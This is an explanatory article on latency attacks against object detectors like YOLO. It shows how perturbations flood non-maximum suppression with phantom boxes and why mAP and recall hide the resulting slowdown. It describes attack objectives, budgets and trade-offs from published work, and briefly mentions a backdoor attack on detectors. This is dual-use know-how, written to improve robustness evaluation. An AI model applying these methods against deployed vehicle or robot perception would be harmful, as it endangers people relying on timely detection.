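# Measuring the robustness of object detectors to attacks that slow them down without lowering detection accuracy

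## What is a latency attack on an object detector?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Autonomous vehicles and mobile robots run detectors on live video, where a correct box is of little use if it arrives after the vehicle should have braked. In a latency attack, the attacker manipulates the detector's input (or, more rarely, its weights or hardware) so that the system needs more time or computation to respond. Some of these attacks leave most of the correct boxes in place, so a test that scores only the boxes can miss their effect.

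Latency is the time between the arrival of an input and the output for it. Throughput is the number of inputs a system finishes per second. A percentile is the value that a given percentage of measurements do not exceed. For example, if the 99th percentile of latency is 50 milliseconds (ms), then 99 frames in 100 finish within 50 ms. A deadline is the latest moment at which an output still counts as on time. A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 ms, so a detector that has to finish each frame before the next one arrives has a deadline of 33 ms.

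### One image, from pixels to boxes

The best-known attacks target YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detectors that locate and classify objects in a single pass through one neural network. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) divides the detection pipeline into four steps: preprocessing, the pass through the network, a filter that removes low-confidence boxes, and non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes.

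Preprocessing resizes the image, commonly to 640 by 640 pixels, and rescales the pixel values. In the next step, the forward pass, the network lays three grids of 80×80, 40×40 and 20×20 cells over the image and makes three predictions in every cell. It therefore makes 3 × (6,400 + 1,600 + 400) = 25,200 predictions for every image, whether it shows an empty road or a crowded junction. Each prediction has a box, an "objectness" score (the network's confidence that the box contains any object) and one score per class.

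Nearly all of these predictions are worthless, and the confidence filter removes them in two checks. It first drops every prediction whose objectness is not above a threshold, 0.25 by default. It then multiplies each remaining prediction's objectness by its best class score and applies the same threshold to the product. A prediction with an objectness of 0.6 and a best class score of 0.3 passes the first check but fails the second, because the product is 0.18. Predictions that pass both checks are called candidates, and only these enter NMS. Ordinary driving images produce few candidates. Shapira and colleagues counted about 80 per image, and Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, counted 101.

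Eighty candidates are still too many, because the detector usually predicts several neighbouring boxes for one car. NMS reduces each cluster to a single box, and the remaining boxes are the detector's output.

### How NMS works, and what it costs

NMS decides whether two boxes are duplicates using their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two 10 by 10 pixel squares are offset horizontally by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. If the offset is 5 pixels, they share 50 and cover 150, and the IoU falls to 0.33. At a threshold of 0.45, a common default for YOLO, NMS removes one of the squares in the first case and keeps both in the second.

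The procedure itself is short:

1. Sort the candidates by confidence, highest first.
2. Move the top candidate to the output.
3. Compute its IoU with every candidate still in the list, and delete those above the threshold.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

This is the rule behind PyTorch's *nms*, the standard function in a widely used machine-learning library.

How long the loop runs depends on what the image contains. If all the candidates overlap heavily, the first round deletes everything except the winner, and *n* candidates cost only *n* − 1 comparisons. If no two of them overlap enough, nothing ever gets deleted. The first box then needs *n* − 1 comparisons, the second *n* − 2, and so on down to 1:

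(*n* − 1) + (*n* − 2) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

For 100 candidates, the sum is 4,950 comparisons. Xia and colleagues reached 13,000 candidates with one of their attacks, which raises the sum to about 84.5 million. A 130-fold increase in candidates therefore requires about 17,000 times as many comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues incorrectly describe this worst case as factorial, O(|*C*|!), where *C* is the set of candidates. They correctly observe that each round removes only one candidate, but the total work is the sum of the work in each round, and a factorial would require the product. At a billion operations per second, a factorial procedure would take about 77 years for 20 candidates. In the same paper's tests, NMS processed about 19,200 candidates in 37 ms.

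According to later analysis, the growth is quadratic. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that filtering takes time proportional to |*C*|, sorting takes |*C*| log |*C*|, and the IoU computation and the pruning each take |*C*|². *PSRR-MaxpoolNMS* (2021), which proposes a faster replacement, also gives quadratic growth for the ordinary algorithm. It reports a time of 512 ms for 8,000 boxes on a desktop processor.

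Common GPU implementations differ from the four-step loop in one way that matters for measurement. They fill in the whole table of pairwise IoU values before they delete anything, so heavy overlap no longer saves much. In the pruning code that Chen and colleagues analyse, a double loop runs over half of that table when every box survives. They also timed NMS on synthetic boxes, with nothing removed, with everything removed in the first round, and with random boxes, and found quadratic growth each time. Their fitted formula is

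*T* = *s*(|*C*|² + |*B*||*C*|)

where *B* is the set of boxes that survive and *s* is a constant for the device. Since *B* can never be larger than *C*, survival can at most double the time. The number of candidates going in has far more leverage than the number of boxes coming out, and an evaluator who records only the final boxes has recorded the less informative number.

NMS time grows more slowly than the quadratic rise in potential comparisons. Chen and colleagues note that fixed overheads dominate while the candidate count is small, and a GPU performs many comparisons at once. In the test with 13,000 candidates, NMS time on a desktop graphics card rose from 1.7 to 11.6 ms, about sevenfold, while potential comparisons rose 17,000-fold. The time also depends on the software. Ultralytics, which publishes recent YOLO versions, supplies its own NMS routine with early termination. Implementations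 also differ in how they separate classes, since NMS should not delete a bicycle's box because it overlaps a pedestrian's. The older method runs the loop once per class, so phantom boxes scattered over many classes add less time than the same number in one class. A newer method shifts each class to its own region of coordinates and processes all the boxes together, so the phantoms' classes hardly affect the running time.

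### Why the forward pass hardly changes

The network performs the same matrix multiplications on every image of a given size, so changing the pixels does not change the number of operations. Shapira and colleagues first tried to slow this stage and failed. The method they borrowed turns zeros inside a network into non-zero values, which slows inference on hardware that skips zeros, but most of the values in YOLO were already non-zero.

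In their video timings, a clean frame took 24.7 ms, including 3 ms for NMS, while an attacked frame took 62.2 ms, including 40.5 ms for NMS. The rest of the processing took 21.7 ms in both cases, so the whole delay came from NMS, the last stage.

The forward pass takes nearly the same time on every image, though caches and memory traffic can shift the clock time even when the operation count is constant. Some networks are exceptions because they stop early on easy inputs, so their forward-pass time does depend on content. Other detectors, including those in *TrackFlood* (2026), don't use NMS, so the question for them is whether the running time of whatever comes after the detector depends on content.

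### What the attacker changes, and how much

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of pixel changes that an attacker computes to produce a particular effect in a model. In a latency attack on an image *x*, the attacker looks for the perturbation *δ* that maximizes the processing time of *x* + *δ*, subject to a limit on the size of *δ*. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is usually written *ε*. Without it, the attacker could replace the image with anything.

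An attack's budget limits how much it may change the image, and the meaning of that limit depends on the norm used. An L∞ budget caps the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. An L2 budget caps the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Shapira and colleagues and Xia and colleagues use L2 budgets as high as 70. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 70 spread evenly over the 1.2 million values of a 640×640 colour image allows a change of about 0.06 per value, or 16 steps, which is about twice the 8/255 limit. An L2 budget also lets the attacker make larger changes in one part of the image by changing the rest less, which an L∞ budget would restrict.

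Running time is a poor target for optimization because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it depends on scheduling and cache behaviour, and attackers cannot compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. Attackers instead maximize a proxy, typically the confidence scores of predictions that the filter would otherwise discard. Each of these predictions that passes the threshold becomes a candidate, and a candidate where no real object exists is a phantom object. Published attacks are designed to increase the number of candidates, but whether this slows the detector depends on the device and the software, so the delay has to be measured.

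Such a pattern is easiest to compute with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Black-box attackers can at most send inputs and observe the responses. Xia and colleagues justify assuming white-box access by observing that many deployed systems use weights anyone can download. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, justify it because white-box tests show how a system performs against the worst-case adversary.

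Timing also limits the attacker. A perturbation tailored to each frame is stronger, but on live video the attacker would have to compute a new one for every frame. A universal perturbation avoids this because it is one fixed pattern, computed in advance and added to every image. *TrackFlood* describes this setting as operationally more realistic but generally weaker. Readers need to know which kind of perturbation produced a reported slowdown.

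### Wrong answers and late answers

Security researchers separate attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that forces a system to perform wrongly and produce the predictions the attacker wants, as when a detector overlooks a pedestrian. An availability attack disrupts timely and reliable access to the system's service. The NIST taxonomy classifies "energy-latency attacks" as availability attacks and describes them as needing only black-box access, but most of the detector attacks above assume white-box access.

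An attack on NMS can aim to reduce accuracy or to add delay. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacked NMS by shrinking the predicted boxes until they no longer overlapped, so that NMS could not remove them. The goal was to ruin the output, and mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors, fell to 0. Any accuracy test would catch that. A latency attack can use much the same method while trying to keep the original detections intact. The two kinds of attack overlap in their effects, because a phantom object that survives NMS is both a wrong output and a source of delay. They differ in the attacker's goal, and therefore in which measurement is likely to reveal them.

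A familiar availability attack on computer networks is to flood a server with traffic. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) stress that a latency attack does not need heavy traffic. A single image of ordinary size causes a disproportionate amount of internal work, so limits on request rates and file sizes often fail to stop it. They compare the attack to specially written text strings that make a pattern-matching program run almost endlessly.

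### Where the idea came from

Engineers knew that NMS could become slow before anyone attacked it. *BlitzNet* (2017), which presents a real-time detector, reports that NMS sometimes became the bottleneck when a class had many boxes. The detector therefore passes only the 400 highest-scoring boxes per class to NMS. The observation attracted little attention, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the usual testing conditions, where images are clean and NMS takes negligible time on a high-end GPU.

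The idea for this attack came from elsewhere in machine learning. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that a neural network can use very different amounts of time and energy on two inputs of the same size. For example, a translation system may split the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" into 4 pieces, but split it into 7 if one letter is wrong, and each piece adds work. With a 50-character input, Shumailov and colleagues raised the response time of Microsoft's online translator from 1 ms to 6 seconds. The paper was posted in June 2020 and appeared at an IEEE security symposium in 2021. They called their attack the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning components of such systems. The effect was much weaker on image models.

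Shapira and colleagues applied the idea to detectors in 2022, in what they present as the first availability attack on a complete detection pipeline. They found no way to slow the forward pass, so they targeted NMS instead. They optimized a universal perturbation to increase the number of candidates, shrink the boxes, and preserve the clean image's detections. They aimed to preserve those detections so that the attack would go unnoticed for longer.

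## Why can mAP stay the same while a detector slows down?

Mean average precision (mAP) doesn't measure time, so a delay alone doesn't change it. A latency attack also adds thousands of wrong boxes, but these often barely change mAP because the calculation ranks boxes by confidence, averages over classes and drops the lowest-ranked boxes from long lists.

### How mAP is calculated

The calculation starts by matching the detector's boxes to the ground truth, the boxes that human annotators drew. A predicted box is a true positive (TP) if it has the right class and its IoU with an annotated object reaches a set threshold, often 0.5. Each object can match only one box. A second box on the same car is therefore a false positive (FP), and so is a phantom object on an empty road. An object that no box matches is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

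precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of the boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects that the detector found. Both change with the confidence threshold, but average precision (AP) doesn't require choosing one. For a single class, the scoring program sorts the boxes from the whole test set by confidence and goes down the list, recalculating precision and recall after every box. Recall can only rise, while precision drops at each false box and recovers at each correct one. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

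The most common version comes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. It first smooths the curve by giving each recall level *r* the best precision *p* that the detector reaches at that level or any higher one. It then averages 101 readings:

AP = (1/101) Σ*ᵣ* max { *p*(*r*′) : *r*′ ≥ *r* }, for *r* = 0, 0.01, …, 1

Recall levels that the detector never reaches count as zero. COCO's mAP is the mean of these values over all *K* classes and over ten IoU thresholds *t*, from 0.50 to 0.95:

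mAP = (1/10*K*) Σ*c* Σ*t* AP(*c*, *t*)

The names for these averages vary between papers. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "AP" for the average over classes at one IoU threshold and reserves "mAP" for the average over thresholds.

Neither these formulas nor the software that computes mAP uses the detector's running time. Hugging Face hosts a lightly modified copy of COCO's official scoring code. For each box, the code reads an image number, a class, a position and a confidence score, and its only timer measures how long the scoring takes. A detector that needs 20 ms per image and one that needs 20 seconds get the same mAP if they return the same boxes. Streaming AP does account for delay, but few robustness tests of detectors use it.

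### Ten thousand phantoms that cost nothing

Suppose a test set has ten objects of one class. The detector finds nine of them, all with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and makes no mistakes. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and there is nothing beyond, so AP is 0.9. (COCO's 101 readings give 91/101, or 0.901.)

An attacker now adds 10,000 phantom objects, each with a confidence of 0.26. They all rank below the nine true boxes, so recall has already reached 0.9 before the scoring program counts the first phantom. The phantoms lower precision but don't change recall, so the precision-recall curve drops vertically and the area under it, which is the AP, stays at 0.9. A deployed system that shows every box with a confidence above 0.25 now outputs 10,009 boxes, of which nine are correct, so its precision has fallen from 1 to about 0.0009.

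Suppose the attacker instead adds only nine phantoms but gives them more confidence than any true box. Up to the last true box, the list holds nine true and nine false boxes, so precision is 0.5. This is the highest precision on the curve, so smoothing extends it back to the start, and AP is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

| Output for ten objects | AP | Recall at 0.25 | Precision at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine true boxes | 0.90 | 0.9 | 1 |
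| The same, plus 10,000 phantoms ranked below them | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| The same, plus 9 phantoms ranked above them | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Nine phantoms ranked above the correct detections halve the score, while 10,000 ranked below them don't change it. But the 10,000 phantoms create far more work for NMS. If none of the boxes overlap, NMS makes about 50 million comparisons for the 10,009 candidates in that case, compared with 153 for the 18 candidates in the first.

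The example slightly understates how much the attack lowers AP, because real detectors also find some objects with low confidence. If the clean detector had found the tenth object with confidence 0.10, clean AP would be 1. Under attack, 10,000 phantoms would rank between that box and the other nine, precision at the tenth true box would be 10/10,010, and AP would drop to about 0.9. Low-ranked phantoms therefore reduce only the part of AP that comes from true boxes ranked below them.

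Researchers knew about this weakness in mAP before anyone built a latency attack. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) complained that mAP depends only on the order of the boxes within each class, and drew two detectors with different outputs that both get a perfect score. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) described a test on COCO images in which every true box had a confidence of 100% and every surplus duplicate had 90%, and the output still got a perfect mAP. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) states the rule that false boxes don't affect AP if they score lower than the lowest-scoring true box.

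A detector's mAP can even rise when it reports more false boxes. In *Beyond mAP*, Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues (2022) studied models that outline objects instead of boxing them, which researchers score in the same way. In one comparison, they replaced ordinary NMS with a variant that lowers the confidence of overlapping predictions instead of deleting them. The change added 5 true positives and 286 false ones, and the false ones did not lower AP. They also cite a trick from DETR, a detector that makes a fixed number of predictions per image. When the most likely class for a prediction is "background", the program substitutes the second most likely class. The detector then reports 100 objects in every image, and its mAP rises by 2 points.

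These cases show that the problem also arises in ordinary development, without an attacker. A detector can output many low-confidence boxes without lowering its mAP, and sometimes the extra boxes raise it.

### Averaging over classes, and the limit of 100

Phantoms that outrank true boxes can still have little effect on mAP if they all belong to one class. In the last row of the table, AP fell by 0.45. If that class is one of COCO's 80 and the other 79 are unharmed, mAP falls by 0.45/80, or about 0.006, which is close to the difference between two training runs. On a test set with four classes, the same attack would lower mAP by 0.11, which would be obvious. Shapira and colleagues chose "car" as the only target class for their phantoms because it is relevant to driving and because a single class also suits the older form of NMS that handles classes separately. A side effect of this choice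 is a smaller drop in mAP.

Phantom boxes of a class that never occurs in the test set have no effect on mAP, because COCO's evaluation code leaves classes without annotated objects out of the mean. For example, if an attack adds phantom zebras to a test set of city streets with no real zebras, mAP stays exactly the same as long as the other boxes don't change.

*Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) proposes a variant of mAP that pools the boxes of all classes into a single ranking. A detector then scores well only if it ranks its true boxes of every class above its false boxes of any class, so a flood of false boxes in one class could lower the whole score rather than just one of the 80 class scores that mAP averages. Pooling wouldn't help with the 10,000 phantoms at 0.26, though, because they would be at the bottom of the pooled list as well.

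The scoring code also discards most of a very long list of boxes. When COCO's official code matches boxes to objects, it sorts the boxes for each image and class and keeps only the top 100, so with 80 classes, up to 8,000 boxes from one image can count. Dave and colleagues instead describe benchmark limits of this kind as applying to the whole image, shared by all classes. A shared limit usually comes from elsewhere, such as the detector's own settings. Ultralytics, for example, sets a default maximum of 300 detections per image.

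For an attack that produces 13,000 phantom cars in one image, the distinction matters less than the size of the cut. If the image shows nine real cars and the detector ranks them first, the code scores them together with 91 phantoms and never looks at the other 12,909. On clean images, the discarded boxes are nearly worthless anyway. When Dave and colleagues raised the limit on a detector's output from 100 to 10,000 boxes per image, AP on COCO went from 37.4 to 37.5. (The effect was much larger on a dataset with 1,203 classes, where AP rose from 18.2 to 26.1.)

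A limit on the number of detections can also reveal an attack by lowering mAP. If 100 phantom cars outrank the real ones in an image, the real cars drop out of the list and count as missed. If the limit is shared across classes, confident phantom cars can push out pedestrians too.

### Accuracy tests and deployed systems use different thresholds

Calculating AP requires a long list of boxes to trace the precision-recall curve, so accuracy tests use a very low confidence threshold. Ultralytics' software defaults to 0.001 for validation, which calculates mAP, and 0.25 for prediction, the mode that a deployed system would use.

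A worthless prediction with a confidence of 0.10 is included in the accuracy test, but a deployed system filters it out before NMS. If an attack raises its confidence to 0.26, the prediction passes the filter and gives NMS another candidate to process. In the accuracy test, the list of predictions stays the same length, and this one only moves above any true boxes with confidences between 0.10 and 0.26. Thousands of such changes can overload NMS in deployment while only slightly reordering the list in the accuracy test.

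The low threshold also makes an accuracy run a poor way to measure the slowdown. At 0.001, many more predictions from a clean image pass the filter than in deployment, so the clean run is already slow. The ratio of attacked to clean running time will therefore be smaller than it would be at 0.25.

Threshold settings can also change the results of other robustness tests. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists the success rates of physical attacks at several confidence thresholds. The rate rises from 40.7% at a threshold of 0.1 to 67.9% at 0.7 against YOLO26s, a recent YOLO model, and from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4 against GDINO-Tiny, a detector that isn't restricted to a fixed list of classes. Attacks that add phantom objects should instead become less effective as the threshold rises, because fewer of those objects pass it. Results for both kinds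 of attack are hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported.

### What an attack must achieve for mAP to survive

For mAP to stay the same, the true boxes must keep the right class and, because COCO averages over IoU thresholds up to 0.95, stay almost exactly in place. A box that the perturbation shifts to an IoU of 0.67 counts as correct at only four of the ten thresholds. The phantom boxes must also not suppress true boxes during NMS, which happens when a phantom of the same class has a higher confidence and overlaps a true box by more than the NMS threshold.

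The phantoms then have to rank below most of the true boxes in their class across the whole test set, because the scoring code pools detections from all images before sorting them. A phantom car with a confidence of 0.5 on an empty road outranks a real car with 0.4 in another image. An attacker can ignore this condition if the phantoms belong to one class among many, or to a class that is absent from the test set. Finally, the true boxes must not be cut off by the limits on the list's length.

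Low confidence does not make phantoms less effective at causing delay. A phantom with a confidence of 0.26 enters NMS just as one at 0.9 does, and if nothing overlaps, it needs as many comparisons. The attacker therefore has no reason to aim for high confidence. Part of the objective that Shapira and colleagues optimized rewards raising a prediction's confidence, but only up to the threshold of 0.25, after which it drops the prediction. They did this to focus the attack on predictions still far from the threshold, but it should also tend to leave phantoms near the bottom of the ranking.

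The conditions on the true boxes are harder to meet. A perturbation strong enough to create thousands of phantoms usually also disturbs the real detections, and published attacks vary widely in how many they preserve. Shapira and colleagues reported the recall of original detections but not mAP, so their main results don't show where the phantoms ranked.

### Recall and success rates have the same gap

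Replacing mAP with recall doesn't help, because the formula for recall doesn't include false positives. Phantoms can't affect recall unless they displace true boxes, and recall is 0.9 in all three rows of the table above. The recall of original detections has the same limitation. It is useful for measuring how stealthy an attack is, but it doesn't measure the load on the system.

Many robustness studies instead report an attack success rate, often defined as 1 − TP/*N*, where *N* is the number of annotated objects. In the example, this rate is 0.1 with or without the 10,000 phantoms. Other studies use the relative loss of accuracy, (1 − mAP under attack / clean mAP) × 100, which is zero in the example and would lead a reader to conclude that the attack had failed. Any score that defines success as a loss of accuracy will make a latency attack look harmless if accuracy doesn't change. Gu and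 colleagues similarly conclude that a monitor on a live system may not flag the attack if it only checks that recall or mAP is preserved.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues follows the common practice of measuring an attack's overall effectiveness by the fall in mAP, even though its taxonomy includes attacks that increase inference time and lists *Phantom Sponges* as an example. Its section on "time cost" discusses how long the attacker needs to compute a perturbation, not how much the attack slows the detector.

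Counting boxes can reveal phantom boxes that mAP misses, but it can't replace mAP, because the two can change independently. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) reports the reverse of a latency attack, in which accuracy fell far more than the box count. A standard attack was applied to EMS-YOLO, a detector built from spiking neurons, which exchange binary pulses. The detector kept 71% of its boxes while its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042, because nearly all the remaining boxes were wrong. A monitor that tracked only the number of boxes would have missed most of the damage. This happened in only one of the four spiking detectors tested, and stronger versions of the attack mostly removed boxes instead.

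Kang and Baek subtract the percentage of boxes lost from the percentage of mAP lost. They designed this index for attacks that remove boxes, and a result near zero means the two losses match. If an attack instead raised the number of boxes from 9 to 10,009, the "loss" of boxes would be about −111,000%. The index would then be enormous, making the attack detectable unless someone had set negative losses to zero.

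### What precision and false positives per image add

The simplest correction to mAP is precision at the deployed threshold, which is the share of the system's output boxes that are correct. In the example, it falls from 1 to 0.0009 while AP stays the same. Measuring it requires no new data, only a second pass over the same boxes with the threshold set to 0.25 or whatever the deployed system uses.

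Precision can't fall below zero, though, so it is a poor measure of the size of a flood. With 1,000 phantoms in the example, precision would be 0.009, and with 10,000 it would be 0.0009. Both look like total failure, but the second means about a hundred times as many potential comparisons. False positives per image, the number of false boxes divided by the number of images, avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to the phantoms. Some attack papers already report it. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, reports 1.021 false positives per image for its own patch, 0.352 more than the next best, alongside mAP and the share of missed objects.

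The false positive *rate* is less suitable. It divides false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives, but an image has no definite number of true negatives, which would be absent objects that the detector didn't report.

Precision and false positives per image count only the boxes left after NMS, so they miss the phantom boxes that NMS deletes. A limit on the number of output boxes excludes more phantoms. With a limit of 300 boxes per image, an attack that creates 1,000 phantoms and one that creates 13,000 can produce the same number of false positives.

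### mAP also misjudges attacks on safety

mAP is also a poor measure of the danger from some attacks that don't target latency. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that mAP exaggerates the effect of adversarial patches, which are printed patterns meant to hide a pedestrian from a vehicle's detector.

One paper gives two reasons why mAP can overstate the danger of a patch. The patch may break up the box around a person into several smaller ones, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true box. The scoring program then records several false positives and a missed person. Or the detector may return a single box that is too small. If it covers only the upper 40% of a pedestrian, its IoU is 0.4, which also counts as a miss. In the paper's examples, mAP drops almost to zero although the detector has marked part of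 every person in the image. The paper argues that a vehicle would still slow down or stop, so the patch has not created a hazard. The ordinary success rate has the same fault because it uses the same rule for matching boxes.

Their alternative, the practical attack success rate, is the share of images in which at least one pedestrian has no overlapping box. This is closer to measuring whether the vehicle has detected everyone, provided its planner brakes even for a badly placed box. Under a latency attack, it could be even more misleading than mAP. If boxes around phantom people cover the whole image, every real pedestrian overlaps with at least one, so the attack's success rate is zero. The metric would also count a box as a detection even if it arrived too late for the vehicle to brake.

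Studies of other attacks also suggest that mAP alone does not show what an attack did to a detector's output. *BadDet+* (2026) re-examined a backdoor attack, in which the attacker trains a hidden weakness into the detector and later activates it with a trigger. The earlier work had taken low mAP as proof that objects disappeared. On one detector, mAP was only 4.89 out of 100, but the attack had succeeded in just 28.65% of cases. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) found that mAP and average recall were not enough to distinguish the effects of different patches, and added separate rates for true and false positives.

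Developers use mAP to compare how well detectors rank and place their boxes, but neither ranking nor placement determines whether a system will respond to a person in time. A vehicle could therefore brake too late without any drop in mAP, or still brake despite a sharp one.

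## How much accuracy do published latency attacks preserve?

The strongest published attacks preserve about a fifth of a detector's original detections, or fewer, at the settings that slow it most. Gentler settings preserve roughly 50 to 80% but add much less delay. The attacks' effect on mAP is largely unknown because they were evaluated on recall of the original detections instead.

### Three aims that pull against each other

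In Phantom Sponges, Shapira and colleagues gave each of their three aims (more candidates, smaller boxes, original detections kept) its own term in the loss, the quantity that the optimization reduces:

loss = λ₁ × (confidence shortfall) + λ₂ × (box area) + λ₃ × (lost overlap)

The confidence shortfall is how far the rejected predictions fall below the threshold, so reducing it turns more of them into candidates. The second term is the candidates' average area. For the third, the program matches each final box from the clean image with the final box in the attacked image that overlaps it most, and subtracts their IoU from 1. The term is zero if every original box reappears in exactly the same place.

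The first and third terms conflict, because a perturbation that covers a street with phantom cars also changes the pixels that show the real ones. Shapira and colleagues set λ₃ to 1 − λ₁, so raising one weight lowers the other. When they gave preservation some weight, the phantoms moved to the sides of the image and the centre stayed almost untouched, but when they gave it too much, the optimization returned a blank perturbation, which changes neither the detections nor the detector's speed.

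An attack could score perfectly on the third term and still change the mAP. The term compares only box positions, so it does not penalize a box that stays in place but changes from "person" to "car". It also does not account for how the phantoms rank against the real objects.

### The headline slowdown and the headline recall

Shapira and colleagues tested YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s, the small version of YOLOv5. They drew 2,000 images from each of three datasets: Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD) for driving scenes, a set of street-level photographs with traffic signs, and PASCAL VOC for general photographs. They used 1,500 images per dataset to compute the perturbation and the other 500 to test it, timing each image 30 times and averaging the results.

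On YOLOv5s with driving images, putting all the weight on candidates (λ₁ = 1) sent 19,200 of the 25,200 predictions into NMS, and recall of the original detections was 18%. Lowering λ₁ to 0.7 reduced the candidates to 13,800 and raised recall to 56%. The paper's introduction reports 45% longer inference at 77% recall, but for a weaker attack, with λ₁ at 0.6 and the L2 budget cut from 70 to 30. That attack produced about 9,000 candidates and raised NMS time from 2.2 to 13 ms.

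The paper's video test, in which the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 per second, used the most aggressive setting, which kept 18% of detections on the driving images. The 77% preservation figure comes from a different setting, so Shapira and colleagues did not show that one attack achieves both results. They also call the video slowdown a 251% increase, but processing time rose from 12.3 to 31 seconds, which is 2.5 times as long, or an increase of about 152%.

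The trade-off also depends on the images. The gentler setting kept 77% of detections on BDD and 78% on the traffic-sign images, with around 9,000 candidates each. On PASCAL VOC it kept 72% but produced only 3,000 candidates, and NMS time rose to just 5.4 ms. Unlike in general photographs, objects in road scenes tend to appear in the same places. This leaves predictable room for phantoms, which makes it easier to add them without losing real detections.

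An attack can also suppress detections without adding delay. When Shapira and colleagues applied the aggressive perturbation computed for YOLOv5s to YOLOv3, recall was 10%, but only 10 candidates reached NMS, which took 2.1 ms. An accuracy test would have made this look like a serious attack, even though it failed to slow the detector.

### Later attacks face much the same trade-off

Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond PhantomSponges*, replaced the box-area term with one that directly reduces the overlap between boxes. They report that NMS time on YOLOv5s rose by 550%, from 0.8 to 5.2 ms, while the time for the whole pipeline rose by about 49%, from 9.5 to 14.2 ms. Recall at that setting was 54%. They also call the new attack up to 550% more effective than the original, but at the same setting the original attack had produced an almost blank perturbation, with 107 candidates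 against 103 on clean images.

Schoof and colleagues' re-run of the original attack is more informative. Using the settings that produced the 45% and 77% figures, they measured 5,850 candidates, 62% recall and an increase of only 18% in total time. Their different hardware could explain the smaller slowdown, but not the lower recall or the smaller number of candidates. The perturbation is found by optimization, and a second run apparently won't always find one that is as good.

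Larger models kept fewer of their detections, the opposite of what Schoof and colleagues had expected. Under the original attack at these settings, recall fell from 76% on the smallest YOLOv5 to 42% on the largest they tested, while candidates rose from about 3,500 to 10,400. They suggest that when there are more phantom boxes, NMS more often deletes a real box because it overlaps a phantom one.

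Groundswell, an attack by Xia and colleagues, takes a simpler approach to preserving accuracy. It divides the image into three horizontal bands and perturbs only the top and bottom. In 2,000 BDD images, a middle band covering 30% of the image contained over 71% of the objects. The attacker chooses what share of the objects the middle band should protect, and the program adjusts the band's height to match.

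The table gives their results for three models on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. The aggressive setting protects no objects, and the cautious one is meant to protect 80% of them.

| Model and input | Candidates | NMS time (ms) | Total time (ms) | Recall of original detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, clean | 101 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 100% |
| YOLOv5s, aggressive | 19,000 | 30.7 | 41.4 | 18.1% |
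| YOLOv5s, cautious | 13,000 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 64.3% |
| YOLOv8s, clean | 52 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 100% |
| YOLOv8s, aggressive | 6,400 | 5.2 | 18.2 | 21.2% |
| YOLOv8s, cautious | 4,400 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 69.6% |
| YOLOv11s, clean | 50 | 1.6 | 15.3 | 100% |
| YOLOv11s, aggressive | 7,500 | 6.4 | 20.9 | 8.7% |
| YOLOv11s, cautious | 6,200 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 50.1% |

Xia and colleagues write that the aggressive attack on YOLOv5s increases candidates more than 300-fold and execution time by about 250%, but their table shows smaller increases. Candidates rise from 101 to 19,000, a 188-fold increase, and execution time rises from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, a 172% increase. Gu and colleagues noticed the mismatch in their survey and use the values from the table, which is the sensible choice.

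On YOLOv5s, the cautious attack increases the total time by 58%, but the detector keeps only 64% of its detections. This loss is larger than expected from the setting, because if 80% of the objects lie in a band that the attack does not change, at least 80% should still be detected. The perturbation must therefore hide some objects whose own pixels it does not change, probably because the network also uses the surrounding image to recognize them.

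The newer models slow down much less. On YOLOv8s, the cautious attack adds 1.4 ms to the total time, and even that figure is unreliable. Total time minus NMS time is 11.3 ms on clean images, 13.0 ms under the aggressive attack and 10.5 ms under the cautious one. This remainder should be about the same in all three cases, so the unexplained variation is larger than the slowdown. The rise in NMS time under the cautious attack, from 1.5 to 3.7 ms, is better evidence that the attack had an effect.

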